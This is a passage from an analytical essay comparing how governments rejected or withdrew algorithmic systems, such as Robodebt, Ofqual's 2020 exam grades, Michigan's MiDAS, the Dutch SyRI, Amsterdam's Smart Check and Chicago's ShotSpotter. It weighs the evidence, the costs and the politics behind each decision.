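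Walker had taken over that year from the director who brought in the system, so she could admit that it had failed without admitting a mistake of her own. This is consistent with research on escalation of commitment. Removing the system also caused little disruption, because its alerts supplemented the work of caseworkers who were still there. The case is evidence against a general rule that governments stop using such systems only when a court makes them. It does not show that Illinois would have launched the system on the same evidence. The state would probably have rejected a proposed system that predicted thousands of near-certain deaths or injuries.

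### Looking for welfare fraud in two Dutch cities

Amsterdam and Rotterdam are a closer match in law and purpose. Both cities wanted an algorithm to choose which welfare cases staff should investigate. Investigators would save time, and honest claimants would benefit if fewer of them came under suspicion. But anyone a model wrongly flagged would face intrusive questions about their money and private life.

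Rotterdam used its model from 2017 to 2021 to rank the roughly 30,000 people already receiving welfare there. The consultancy Accenture built the first version, which used 315 pieces of information about each person. In 2021 the Rotterdam Court of Audit, the city's spending watchdog, warned that the model could produce biased results, and the city suspended it that year. In 2023 *Wired* and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports examined the model and found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's score.

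Amsterdam took more care with its own system, Smart Check, which assessed new applications for welfare. Its developers left out nationality and other sensitive details, tested for bias and hired outside reviewers. An early version wrongly flagged too many people without Dutch nationality, so they reweighted the data. A council representing welfare recipients still objected to the whole idea. In 2023 the city tried Smart Check on real applications. Results published in 2025 by *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* showed that the system was now biased against Dutch nationals and women, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project in November 2023, and caseworkers continued to assess applications without it.

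By then the city had spent roughly €500,000 and several years on Smart Check. Amsterdam still stopped rather than try another round of repairs, so past spending does not always keep officials from ending a project. The pilot was short and designed to answer a clear question, so continuing would have required a decision. The city also still had its caseworkers and their ordinary procedure. An end date for a pilot helps only when somebody has such results to judge.

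Rotterdam used its model for about four years but withdrew it within months of the watchdog's warning. The city seems to have been slower to look for evidence than to act on it. It owned the model throughout and could have tested it as Amsterdam did. An owner who never tests a running system never has to decide whether the results are bad enough to stop it. Amsterdam's officials had to examine the evidence to decide whether to launch, while Rotterdam's faced no comparable requirement until the auditors arrived.

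### Bans on facial recognition that did not last

Governments can also reverse their refusals. In December 2020 the New Orleans city council banned police from using facial recognition. In July 2022, after violent crime rose and the police and the mayor pressed for a change, the council allowed its use in investigations of violent crime. A 2021 Virginia law barred local police from using the technology without specific permission from the legislature. A year later the legislature allowed it again, with conditions on accuracy and the purposes of a search.

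Both bans lasted less than two years. A simple preference for the status quo should have protected them, because under a ban the status quo is not using the system. But the police were organised and knew what they wanted, while the people who benefited from the bans were mostly residents who would never learn whether a search might have picked them out. Interests that help keep a system running can therefore also help overturn a decision not to use one.

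These reversals weaken the idea that a government's refusal of a system lasts. They do not show that refusing facial recognition was as hard as withdrawing it would have been, because the evidence changed along with the politics. The bans were also less clearly pre-emptive than they look, because New Orleans police had already obtained facial recognition searches through other agencies and some Virginia officers had tried commercial products. Part of the pressure to lift the bans may have come from people who missed a tool they had used.

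New Orleans moved from a ban on facial recognition to limited permission, and its police then used it in a way that the council does not appear to have approved. In 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that they had been receiving live facial recognition alerts from a private camera network, in apparent conflict with the 2022 rules. The police paused the alerts.

### Openness and other differences within the pairs

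None of these pairs isolates the effect of a launch. New Zealand and Denmark have different laws and welfare systems from Oregon and Illinois. Missouri's rule determined eligibility, while the first Arkansas algorithm divided up hours. The systems also differ in quality. Amsterdam's developers worked hard to remove bias, so officials there might have judged Rotterdam's model more harshly than their own at any stage.

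Openness is the difference that most complicates comparing the two states. Missouri published its draft, so outsiders could test it before anyone lost care. Arkansas recipients learned of the algorithm when their care hours were cut, and they needed a lawsuit to find the coding mistake. A government willing to publish a draft may also be more willing to listen to critics. Openness could therefore explain both why critics found the problem early and why officials gave way, even if launching had no effect. Separating the two explanations would require a government that is equally open about its proposals and its running systems.

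Officials who withdrew a system also tended to have an alternative ready. Illinois and Amsterdam had their caseworkers, and Oregon had chosen a new process. Arkansas, which had lost federal permission to use its old method, took longest to withdraw its system. This pattern fits the cost explanation better than a general attachment to existing systems, though with so few cases it could easily be chance.

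| System and its work | Who stood to gain and lose | Evidence | Who stopped it, and when | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missouri: eligibility for home care | State budget and newly eligible people; current recipients | Audits projected losses of 66%, then 19% | State health department dropped both drafts before launch | A revised rule, in sole use since October 2024 |
| Arkansas: weekly hours of home care | State budget; disabled and elderly recipients | Large cuts in hours; a coding mistake found in court | State court, May 2018, after 28 months | A new tool in 2019, still in use in June 2026 |
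| New Zealand: risk of child maltreatment | Children at risk; families wrongly flagged | About half of the top-scoring tenth had confirmed maltreatment | Minister, 2015, before use | A related tool in Allegheny County |
| Gladsaxe: vulnerable children | Children at risk; families under surveillance | Objections to combining family records | Danish authorities, 2018, before use | No national scheme |
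| Oregon: screening of abuse reports | Screeners and children at risk; families wrongly investigated | Racial disparities in a related tool | State agency, 2022, after more than three years | Structured Decision Making |
| Illinois: risk of death or serious injury | Children at risk; families wrongly flagged and children missed | Thousands of extreme scores; deaths not flagged | New agency director, 2017, after about two years | Caseworkers without the alerts |
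| Amsterdam: checks on welfare applications | Investigators; applicants wrongly flagged | Bias and no improvement over caseworkers | Alderman, 2023, after a short live pilot | Ordinary checks by caseworkers |
| Rotterdam: investigations of welfare recipients | Investigators; recipients wrongly flagged | Watchdog's warning of bias | City, 2021, after about four years | Journalists examined the model in 2023 |
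| New Orleans and Virginia: police facial recognition | Police; people wrongly identified | Concerns about bias and surveillance | City council, 2020; state legislature, 2021 | Both allowed limited use in 2022 |

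## Harmful algorithms withdrawn in days and in years

In August 2020, England's exam regulator withdrew its algorithm's grades four days after students received them. Australia's government stopped Robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, in November 2019, five years after lawyers advised one of its departments that the method did not comply with the law. Having a ready alternative cannot by itself explain this difference, although it seemed to make withdrawal easier in Illinois and Amsterdam. Australia could have stopped demanding the money at any time and kept paying benefits as usual.

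Two more systems help test what determines how quickly a harmful algorithm is withdrawn. Michigan's MiDAS accused people of unemployment fraud, and the Dutch government's SyRI flagged people for fraud investigations.

| System | First warning | Officials knew of harm in use | Decision to stop | Redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam grades, England | 16 March 2020, regulator's advice to ministers | 13 August 2020, results day | 16 August 2020 | Better of two grades, announced 17 August 2020 |
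| Robodebt, Australia | November 2014, legal advice | By January 2017, when the department paused it | November 2019 | Refunds from 2020; latest settlement approved June 2026 |
| MiDAS, Michigan | Date unclear | Date unclear; critical state audits came in 2016 | August 2015, for automatic fraud findings | $20 million settlement, finally approved January 2024 |
| SyRI, Netherlands | Date unclear; opponents' case registered in 2018 | No public measure of its errors | 5 February 2020, by a court | The case concerned the law, not compensation |

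Robodebt lasted five years after the first legal advice and almost three years after the pause. But it ended only about two months after the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser on such questions, found fault with it.

### Four days in August

In March 2020 the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic and told the regulator, Ofqual, to produce calculated grades instead. Schools estimated each student's grade and ranked the students in each subject. An algorithm then adjusted the estimates, partly based on the school's past results, as the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* explains. This kept grades close to those of previous years, but a strong student could lose a grade because earlier students at her school had done poorly.

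Ofqual officials told the House of Commons Education Committee that they had expected problems and warned the government (*The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children's services*, 2020). On 16 March they advised ministers that adjusting the estimates fairly for every student would be "challenging, if not impossible". On 1 May they sent ministers a paper that raised the risk of widespread dissatisfaction, and on 7 August they briefed the prime minister's office on the risk to students whose performance was unusual for their school.

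Ofqual tested 11 or 12 versions of the algorithm and chose the most accurate. It expected about 98 per cent of A-level grades to be right to within one grade, but a student can lose a university place over one grade. Roger Taylor, Ofqual's chair, told the MPs that if 1,000 students each have an 80 per cent chance of an A, about 200 will miss it in a normal year because the exam goes badly. The algorithm had to give a lower grade to 200 students who had never sat the exam, and any of them could reasonably say they were A-grade students.

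When the results came out on 13 August, the algorithm had lowered almost 40 per cent of teachers' assessments by at least one grade, according to Research Live's *Statistics body calls for exam results review*. That morning it created a large group of identifiable losers, like the rejected applicants in the building-permit example. The students could find out what had happened to them more easily than those applicants could, because they knew that an algorithm was responsible and their schools held the grades it had overruled.

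Williamson had already tried to head off protests by announcing that students could appeal using their mock exam results. Ofqual published rules for these appeals on the afternoon of Saturday 15 August. Williamson's office had agreed to the rules, but he telephoned that evening to object, and Ofqual's board met at about ten o'clock. Its members thought that appeals would give 85 to 90 per cent of candidates their school's estimate anyway, but that a few would be left out and others might lose university places during the wait. On Sunday evening Ofqual decided to abandon the calculated grades and give students the school's estimate or the algorithm's grade, whichever was higher. Taylor (2020) announced the decision on Monday in *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual*.

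The exam case counts against the claim that a body needs stronger evidence of harm to stop a system than to refuse it. Ofqual knew before results day how far the algorithm's grades differed from the schools' estimates, and it went ahead. It then withdrew the grades although their accuracy had not changed. The public's reaction had changed, and Taylor told the MPs that the fundamental mistake was to believe the public would ever accept such grades. If public anger counts as evidence of harm, that evidence was stronger on 16 August than on 12 August, and the case is weaker evidence against the claim.

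An exam algorithm is also unusually easy to give up because it runs once. Nobody had reorganised an office around it, and Ofqual had held the schools' estimates since June. The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland used different models that summer and also reissued grades from schools' estimates, so the quick reversal was not unique to Williamson or to Ofqual's method. But the four decisions were not independent, because Scotland reversed first and made it harder for the others to hold out.

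### Robodebt and the savings in the budget

Robodebt looked for people who had earned more than they reported while on benefits. It took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported for each fortnight. Suppose someone earned $26,000 from July to December, then lost the job and claimed benefits from January to June. Averaging would make it look as if they had earned $1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. Anyone who could not prove otherwise received a demand for repayment.

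In November 2014, before the scheme started, the Department of Social Services obtained advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation", the law journal LSJ reports. The Department of Human Services still took the proposal forward, and a Cabinet committee approved it in March 2015 from papers that mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services while they were preparing those papers.

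By the end of 2016, journalists and campaigners were attacking the scheme as inaccurate and possibly illegal. Human Services paused it in January 2017 to improve how it treated recipients, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry. The commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman. In April the Ombudsman decided that the scheme was operating lawfully, and the scheme resumed. The suspension ended with an official clearance that the scheme's defenders could use against later critics, whereas in Coate and Morris's model a suspension can weaken a policy's defenders.

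Tribunal members repeatedly struck down averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Each decision helped only the person who had appealed, and the government kept using the method for everybody else. It announced that it would stop raising debts on averages alone only after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that averaging did not comply with social security law.

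A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to gather evidence, examined why officials had persisted. In her preface, reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), its head, Catherine Holmes, wrote of public servants going to great lengths "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* notes that the government had put Robodebt in its 2015–16 Budget as part of a package that ministers expected to save $1.5 billion over five years. Once a government has published a saving, it can cancel the measure only by replacing the money with another cut, a tax or borrowing. Before the Budget, ministers could have dropped the proposal and left the figure out.

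Robodebt supports the claim less clearly than its duration suggests. The 2014 advice neither prevented the launch nor ended the scheme, because officials kept it from the decision-makers. Concealment could therefore explain both failures, even if the threshold for withdrawing a system were the same as the threshold for not deploying it. The evidence is stronger from 2017 onwards. By then the government faced public criticism and adverse tribunal decisions, and it is hard to imagine a Cabinet committee approving a new scheme with that record.

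### Harm that the victims could not see

People whom MiDAS accused of fraud often learned of it too late to object. From October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the $47 million system to decide fraud cases automatically. The system searched records going back six years, so it could accuse someone over a claim from 2007. In April 2016 the state auditor found that the agency had not properly notified accused people in 2014, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

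The system produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases by August 2015. The best-known figure, a 93 per cent error rate, comes from the state's first review and, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*, applies to findings that no human had checked. By early 2017, the state had confirmed that more than 20,000 of the roughly 50,000 findings were false, or about 40 per cent, and was still reviewing others. The auditor reported that fraud findings were upheld in only 8 per cent of appeals, but people with a good defence are more likely to appeal.

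Michigan's agency ended the automatic findings in August 2015, after 22 months and before the auditor reported, but it did not remove MiDAS. A later audit covered 2.1 million fraud investigations recorded from January 2020 to December 2022, and Michigan Capitol Confidential writes that the agency had closed most of them partly because of rules in MiDAS. The agency withdrew one function and repaired the rest, which helps explain why it could act fairly quickly.

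The people SyRI targeted knew even less. A 2014 Dutch law allowed government bodies to combine their records and search them for signs of benefit and tax fraud that no single agency could detect. They used SyRI in poor neighbourhoods, where residents could not check how it judged them and so could not tell whether it was wrong.

Existing organisations took up the case. Jacobson (2020), in *Govt. use of AI to identify potential welfare fraud violates human rights*, lists privacy groups, the country's largest trade union federation and several citizens among the plaintiffs. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* records the ruling of 5 February 2020 that the legislation breached the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the Convention. The court was worried by SyRI's secrecy, which was part of the original design. Because the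 plaintiffs won by challenging the law, they did not have to show how many people SyRI had wrongly flagged. That was fortunate for them, since there is no public error rate to compare with Michigan's. Without one, nobody can say whether the Dutch government kept SyRI despite evidence that would have stopped its launch.

### Which explanations fit

All four systems became famous because they went wrong, so they cannot show what usually determines how quickly a system is withdrawn, though they can provide counterexamples to a proposed explanation.

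Of these cases, the exam grades best fit the explanation that visible harm leads to withdrawal. Once the harm was visible, ministers would have found it harder to defend doing nothing than doing something. The explanation also fits SyRI, which lasted about six years while its targets remained unaware. But Robodebt continued for almost three years after its harm became national news. People received its letters at different times, and each had to dispute a private debt with a department that held the records. The students were all harmed on the same day, could point to a different grade from their own school, and had university places at stake within weeks. Publicity seems to bring withdrawal faster when the victims share a grievance and a deadline. Visible harm also doesn't easily explain Michigan, where the agency stopped automatic accusations even though many of the accused had not received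 proper notice.

The savings already counted in the budget help explain why Robodebt survived but not why it ended, since the budget still included them in September 2019. The Solicitor-General's advice changed the government's prospects of keeping the money it collected. Michigan also had financial motives. Its unemployment agency had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), and MiDAS imposed large penalties. Yet the agency gave up automatic findings in under two years, so other pressures can apparently outweigh the pressure for revenue even without a court order.

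The exam grades needed a fallback because universities required a grade for each applicant, and without the schools' estimates Ofqual would have had nothing to issue that weekend. The three fraud systems could be stopped without a replacement. Claimants would still receive their benefits, and investigators could still open cases by hand, though they would open fewer. Removing these systems was therefore easier than replacing Arkansas's home-care algorithm, yet two of the three lasted for years. This is the strongest evidence against the view that the practical difficulty of removal explains slow withdrawals.

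Whether the decision-maker had launched the system explains little in these cases. Williamson and Ofqual abandoned their own grades within days. Scott Morrison, who as social services minister had authorised work on the Robodebt proposal in February 2015, was prime minister when the government gave up averaging. Rick Snyder was governor of Michigan throughout the period of automatic findings. The students in Staw's study put more money into their own failing choices, but none of these politicians needed a successor to reverse their decisions. Attachment to their own project might still have affected officials lower down, but it cannot explain Withnell's conduct, because he misled his colleagues before he had a running system to defend.

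Legal liability may explain more than any of these. A body that withdraws a system may be admitting that thousands of past decisions were wrong, and so may owe compensation that it would not owe if it had never deployed the system. Between 2016 and 2019 Robodebt recovered more than $750 million from almost 400,000 people, according to Canberra Daily's *Secret robodebt scandal report made public*. Each year of operation added roughly $200 million to what the government would have to return if it accepted that the method was unlawful. Repayment is not a cost to society, because it returns money to the people who should have had it, but a finance minister sees it as one and has a stronger reason each year to keep the system running. Correcting a grade, by contrast, cost Ofqual almost nothing, and universities had to find the extra places.

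Michigan's agency ended the automatic findings in 2015, but the state kept contesting compensation until its Supreme Court ruled for the claimants in 2022. Deciding on compensation separately may have made it easier to stop the findings, at the claimants' expense.

### What remains after a withdrawal

Johnson and colleagues found that most of the owners they studied neither revisited their system's past decisions nor paid compensation. Johnson and colleagues treat the exam grades as an exception, but even that correction was incomplete. In *The Algorithmic Imprint*, Ehsan, Singh and colleagues (2022) followed the same summer's events in Bangladesh, where many students take British A-levels. They interviewed 33 students and 14 teachers and found that the exam boards had removed the algorithm but kept the information teachers had produced for it.

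The algorithm could not handle ties, so teachers had to rank even very similar students one above the other. All the teachers said this had changed the grades they gave. When the Cambridge exam board withdrew the calculated grades on 17 August, it used the grades teachers had already given. The boards had also wanted records of past work that many Bangladeshi schools had never kept. Some schools held hurried online tests instead, in which students copied from published answer keys, and the results influenced the teachers' grades that replaced the calculated ones.

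None of the 33 students ended up with a lower grade than the algorithm had given them. Ehsan and colleagues also introduced their idea of a lasting "imprint" to the teachers and students in the second round of interviews, which may have encouraged people to see one. Without a fresh set of grades, nobody can count how many students the ranking affected. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and there are signs of it in England. Ofqual's guidance suggested that schools check their estimates against previous years' results, and MPs heard of teachers who believed they could not award more top grades than the year before. Ofqual denied setting such a limit. A student whose teacher had marked her down to match the school's history would have gained nothing from the reversal, because the lower estimate was now her official grade.

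Students with no school to estimate their grades had nothing to fall back on. About 3,300 private candidates, many of them adults or home-educated, did get an A-level grade, fewer than usual. Others had to wait for exams in the autumn.

Michigan acknowledged that the system had accused about 40,000 people, but because of time limits, the $20 million settlement covered only those who first lost wages or other assets on or after 9 March 2015. Lawyers identified about 8,100 of them, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. That comes to about $2,500 each before legal fees, more than eight years after the automatic findings ended. Leaving the software in place also put workers' personal data at risk. In early 2017 the state disclosed that a fault in MiDAS might have exposed the names and Social Security numbers of nearly 1.9 million workers, as Bridge Michigan reported.

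Australia went much further. The government cancelled the debts, refunded what it had collected and in late 2022 paid compensation to around 400,000 people, though 54 per cent of them received less than $300. A court approved another settlement in June 2026, which brought the total cost above $2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). That is more than the whole package was meant to save. About 125,000 people will share the new compensation. In August the company that financed the lawsuit went to the appeal court to dispute its own share, and in September Parliament passed a bill exempting the compensation from tax and income tests.

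A withdrawal can also make governments more reluctant to launch the next system. When England cancelled exams again in January 2021, the education secretary promised to "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms". The Office for Statistics Regulation worried that public bodies would avoid useful models for fear of a similar backlash. *ATO claps back at 'Robodebt' allegations* (Tse, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Australia's treasurer, Jim Chalmers, confirmed a pause in tax office letters about unpaid pension contributions after critics compared them to Robodebt. The tax office responded that it had collected $2.2 billion.

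## Chicago's removal of its gunshot detection system

Many of the people ShotSpotter was meant to protect in Chicago fought to keep it, whereas the students, benefit claimants and residents in the last four cases had little reason to want the algorithms kept. ShotSpotter is a network of microphones that alerts police to gunfire. The city stopped using it in September 2024, days after the council had voted 33 to 14 in favour of keeping it. No court had ordered the shutdown. Two years later, 72 per cent of voters asked the city to start using such technology again.

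### How ShotSpotter worked

ShotSpotter's microphones sit on streetlights and buildings. When they pick up a bang, software locates it and a machine-learning program judges whether it was a gunshot. A reviewer at the company checks the recording for false alarms before the police receive the location and the number of shots. *The Effect of ShotSpotter Technology on Police Response Times* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2023) explains that Chicago gave each alert the same priority as the most urgent 911 calls. Officers had to search within 25 metres of the spot for victims, witnesses and evidence, which took about 20 minutes. Each day, the city sent officers to about 70 alerts, which took up about 75 hours of police time.

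After small trials, Chicago began installing the sensors across whole police districts in January 2017, following a surge in gun violence. By May 2018 they covered 12 of the city's 22 districts, all on the South and West sides. Topper and Ferrazares put the cost at about $8.9 million a year, and Chicago Crusader's *Black Aldermen vote to help Chicago keep ShotSpotter* gives a total of at least $49 million. Mayor Brandon Johnson said the city had spent $100 million, but spending that much would have taken more than 11 years at $8.9 million a year.

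### A contract that ran out

Johnson promised during his 2023 campaign to end the contract, which the city had signed under an earlier mayor, Rahm Emanuel. In February 2024 he announced that he would end it, but the city extended the service to 22 September. That kept it running through the summer and the Democratic National Convention, according to a Chicago Tribune report carried by Northeastern University. If Johnson thought the system useless, he had no safety reason to keep it for the convention. He may have wanted time to prepare, or feared blame if the police were slow to reach a shooting that week.

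In May the council voted 34 to 14 to require its approval before the city removed the sensors from any ward, and Johnson ignored the vote. A working group of officials, activists and others then advised the city to keep the contract until an alternative was ready. South Side Weekly reported that some members refused to sign the recommendations unless they included this one, although the group did not want ShotSpotter to continue as it was. The system's maker, SoundThinking, offered a 48 per cent discount.

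The September ordinance let the police superintendent, Larry Snelling, negotiate a new ShotSpotter contract himself. Snelling supported ShotSpotter, but Mayor Johnson had appointed him and could fire him, and Snelling did not use the power. Johnson promised to veto the ordinance but never did, saying he did not need to because it was unenforceable. The council might also have overridden a veto. Governing's *Chicago Mayor Drops Plan to Veto ShotSpotter Continuation* reports that an alderwoman who had missed the vote planned to oppose Johnson, which would have given his opponents the 34 votes needed for an override.

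The contract's end date gave Johnson the advantage. He could end the service by declining to sign a new contract, while the council had to make him sign, which two-thirds of its members could not do. Detroit's council approved a ShotSpotter contract in 2022 by 5 votes to 4, so one member could have blocked it by changing sides. *I studied ShotSpotter in Chicago and Kansas City* (Piza, 2024) describes Detroit's contract as worth $7 million and covering 40 square miles. Chicago dropped ShotSpotter despite much broader council support than in Detroit, because who had the power to sign mattered more than how many politicians wanted the system.

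### Why aldermen wanted to keep it

Fourteen of the city's 18 Black aldermen voted for the September ordinance, one voted against it and three were absent. Many represented neighbourhoods with high gun violence. Pat Dowell told the council that nobody had called the police when a young man was shot in the early hours at 46th and State. She wanted to keep the sensors until the city found another way to detect gunfire. Desmond Yancy was torn, but said that 72 per cent of residents polled in his ward wanted ShotSpotter or something like it. Aldermen from the most violent police districts also cited police statistics (WBEZ, 2024) showing that officers arrived more than two minutes sooner after an alert alone than when there was also a 911 call.

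The vendor also hired a public relations firm and a lobbyist, and one of its paid consultants, a former police superintendent, campaigned for the system. South Side Weekly reported that the lobbyist helped write the May measure and had given at least $450 to the campaign of its sponsor, David Moore, who denied that the money influenced him. Lobbying may have helped organise the votes, but it does not explain why residents wanted the system.

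ShotSpotter's supporters resisted its removal because they believed the alerts were useful, not because removal would be expensive or disruptive. Police could still answer 911 calls, no other service depended on the alerts, and ending the contract saved nearly $10 million a year. Whether the supporters were right depends on what the alerts achieved.

### The evidence before the shutdown

The criminologist Eric Piza and colleagues studied ShotSpotter in Chicago and Kansas City. In Kansas City, alerts came an average of 93 seconds before the first 911 call about the same gunfire. In Chicago, officers responding to alerts stopped closer to the scene than those responding to calls. Police also recovered more evidence. But the Chicago Justice Project's *What does the science say about ShotSpotter?* (2024) reports that the system did not increase arrests or convictions for gun crimes, or reduce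 those crimes. Results elsewhere vary. SoundThinking cites a study of Winston-Salem, North Carolina, in which serious assaults and homicides fell by 24 per cent in the area with sensors, and a Pittsburgh audit that found quicker responses but no significant fall in crime.

Alerts also took officers away from other emergencies. Chicago's districts received their sensors at different times, and some never did, so Topper and Ferrazares could compare response times with and without them. For top-priority 911 calls, dispatchers took about a minute longer (23 per cent) to send an officer once a district had ShotSpotter, and officers arrived nearly two minutes later. The delays were worse when fewer officers were on duty. Officers were also about 9 per cent less likely to make an arrest, and 14 per cent less likely in cases of domestic battery. Responses to the next most urgent calls slowed too.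 There were tentative signs of a benefit, as 911 calls about guns became less likely to involve an injured victim.

The study's arrival figures are less reliable than its dispatch figures because officers logged their arrival in only 49.3 per cent of the calls they were sent to between 2017 and 2021, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *CPD 911 Response Time Data Collection and Reporting Follow up* (2026). The dispatch times were complete, so the one-minute delay is the firmer result. The Journal of Human Resources published the study in 2026.

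Researchers at the University of Chicago Crime Lab made the strongest case for keeping the system. They compared shootings near the borders between districts with and without sensors. After ShotSpotter went live, the share of victims who died was about 4 percentage points lower on the side with sensors, against an overall rate of 17 per cent. The covered districts had 2,124 shootings in 2023, so a reduction of that size would save about 85 lives a year. In a passage quoted in Star Tribune's *Keep ShotSpotter. New data from Chicago leaves no doubt* (2024), the researchers put the chance of this at roughly three in four, which leaves considerable doubt despite the headline.

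Police records give further reason to doubt that ShotSpotter saved 85 people a year. CBS News reported that 29,829 alerts between January and August 2024 led to aid for 143 victims. In all but seven of those cases, somebody had also called 911. At that rate, the sensors alone led police to 10 or 11 victims a year, some of whom would have survived anyway. If ShotSpotter did save 85 people a year, callers must also have reported most of those shootings, and the alerts must have helped by getting officers there sooner. That is possible, but the city never used the alerts to send paramedics.

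### What happened after the shutdown

Aldermen had warned that people would bleed to death in the street if the sensors were removed. In May 2026 the sociologist Robert Vargas, who leads a separate research group at the university, published the UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter*. It compares police beats that had sensors with beats that did not (beats are the small areas that make up a district). Its best-known finding is that police reached top-priority calls 4.2 minutes faster than before in the beats that lost their sensors. Responses also became faster elsewhere, so the difference in improvement between the two groups is more informative.

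| Periods compared | Improvement in beats that had sensors | Improvement in other beats | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months before and after the shutdown | 4.2 minutes | 2.0 minutes | 2.2 minutes |
| First nine months of 2024 and of 2025 | 2.4 minutes | 1.1 minutes | 1.3 minutes |

In SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures*, chief executive Ralph Clark objected that the six-month comparison sets a spring and summer with ShotSpotter against an autumn and winter without it. Police receive fewer urgent calls in cold weather, and the drop may be greatest in violent neighbourhoods. Clark also argued that if the alerts had been tying up officers, most of the benefit should have come as soon as the alerts stopped. In October and November, however, responses in the former ShotSpotter beats were less than a minute faster than elsewhere,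 and the gap passed two minutes only in December.

Clark expected a year-on-year comparison to show almost no effect. The project's own comparison still shows a difference of 1.3 minutes, although other changes in policing could explain it. Clark's other main objection, which is harder to answer, is that the analysis leaves out calls about gunshots, the calls ShotSpotter was supposed to help with. Vargas said police data did not always separate alerts from 911 reports of gunfire, so he could not compare them. His figures therefore do not show whether shooting victims waited longer.

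*A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* (2026), published in City Journal, which has no stake in the contract, argues that the alerts were unlikely to have slowed other responses much. Chicago's police received 30,000 to 50,000 top-priority calls a month, compared with 2,000 to 3,000 alerts that came without a 911 call. But the alerts were concentrated in 12 districts, where they made up a larger share of the work. The year-on-year improvement in response times is in the direction that Topper and Ferrazares's study would predict, and is somewhat smaller than the delay they found when the sensors were introduced. Together, the two results make it more likely that the alerts slowed other responses, though neither proves the other.

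Homicides fell by 32.1 per cent in the beats that had sensors between the first nine months of 2024 and the same period in 2025. They fell by about 28 per cent citywide, according to WTTW News' *Steep Drop in Homicides Continued for Full Year After ShotSpotter Was Removed* (2025). Violent crime fell by about 11 per cent both in those beats and citywide. Removing the sensors may have had nothing to do with these declines, because murders were falling across the country and Chicago had expanded its violence prevention programmes.

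The warnings can still be checked against these figures. At a fatality rate of 17 per cent, the 2,124 shootings in 2023 would have killed about 360 people. If the shutdown had caused 85 extra deaths a year, homicides should have fallen more slowly in the affected beats than in the rest of the city, unless something else had offset the effect, but they fell slightly faster. Ten extra deaths would have been an increase of about 3 per cent, far too small to notice in a year when homicides fell by almost a third.

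WTTW News' *CPD Officers Responded Faster to 911 Calls on South, West Sides* (2026) reports that Vargas said ShotSpotter had clearly wasted officers' time on "wild goose chases". He was more cautious about what his figures proved. According to WBBM Newsradio's *ShotSpotter study author breaks down data for City Council*, he told aldermen, "I'm not telling you that turning ShotSpotter off produced these numbers." He did say that the catastrophe people had predicted had not happened. Johnson went further and presented the study as proof that his policies were working.

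### Victims with names

Soon after the shutdown, somebody shot 19-year-old Sierra Evans on the city's East Side, and nobody found her body until the next morning. Her death gave ShotSpotter's supporters a specific victim to cite when they argued for the sensors. One of them, an alderwoman, asked how a woman could be there for nine hours without anyone coming, and others said the system would have brought the police much sooner. Nobody can know whether it would have detected the shot or whether she could have lived, and Type Investigations (2024) found that the system routinely missed shootings in the area it covered.

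People who waited longer for police because of the alerts are much harder to find. A woman who calls 911 about a violent partner and waits two extra minutes will not know that the nearest officers are looking for shell casings a few streets away. Even if her partner escapes arrest, nothing in her case shows that an alert was responsible. Researchers can detect the harm only by averaging thousands of calls. It is diffuse in the sense used earlier, though it may be serious for her.

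Response times had improved by an average of 8.5 minutes in six of the eight police beats in Peter Chico's ward, according to WTTW News. Chico, a former police officer who represents the Southeast Side, was not persuaded. "What about when there are no calls?" he asked. He judged the system by the number of shooting victims left in the street because nobody had phoned, which data on other emergencies could not show.

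Some of ShotSpotter's harms also fell on identifiable people. In March 2021 a police officer responding to an alert shot and killed Adam Toledo, who was 13. Johnson blamed the system for his death, and calls to cancel the contract grew. The city also agreed to pay $500,000 to a man whom prosecutors had charged with murder on the basis of an alert. Both sides could therefore cite individual cases, but there were no identifiable victims of slower responses to other calls, perhaps the most widespread harm.

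After the shutdown, ShotSpotter's supporters could blame Johnson for a death in an unreported shooting, which before the sensors were installed would have been blamed on the gunman and perhaps on neighbours who did not call. A city that had never bought the system would not face that accusation. Atlanta's police turned it down because it cost too much, the Chicago Crusader reported, but neither the price nor doubts about its effect on crime persuaded Chicago's council to give it up.

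Better data might have settled some of this before the vote. Vargas told aldermen that SoundThinking owned the sensor data under the contract, so the city could not check the company's claims independently.

### The search for a replacement

Hours before the shutdown, Johnson's administration began looking for other technology. Nine companies bid, including SoundThinking. The city asked for a system that would cover all of Chicago and report incidents within 60 seconds with 95 per cent accuracy, but it is unclear whether any product can do that. The city set aside $9 million in its 2025 budget and $5 million for 2026, but in June 2026 it still had not chosen a company. *Chicago's search for ShotSpotter replacement stalls amid delays from Procurement Department* (Gallardo, 2026) quotes Brian Hopkins, chair of the council's public safety committee, asking the mayor to get on with it or admit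 that he did not want a replacement.

Once the sensors were off, any delay in choosing a system left Chicago without gunshot detection. Johnson could avoid both buying one and openly refusing to by saying he was still searching.

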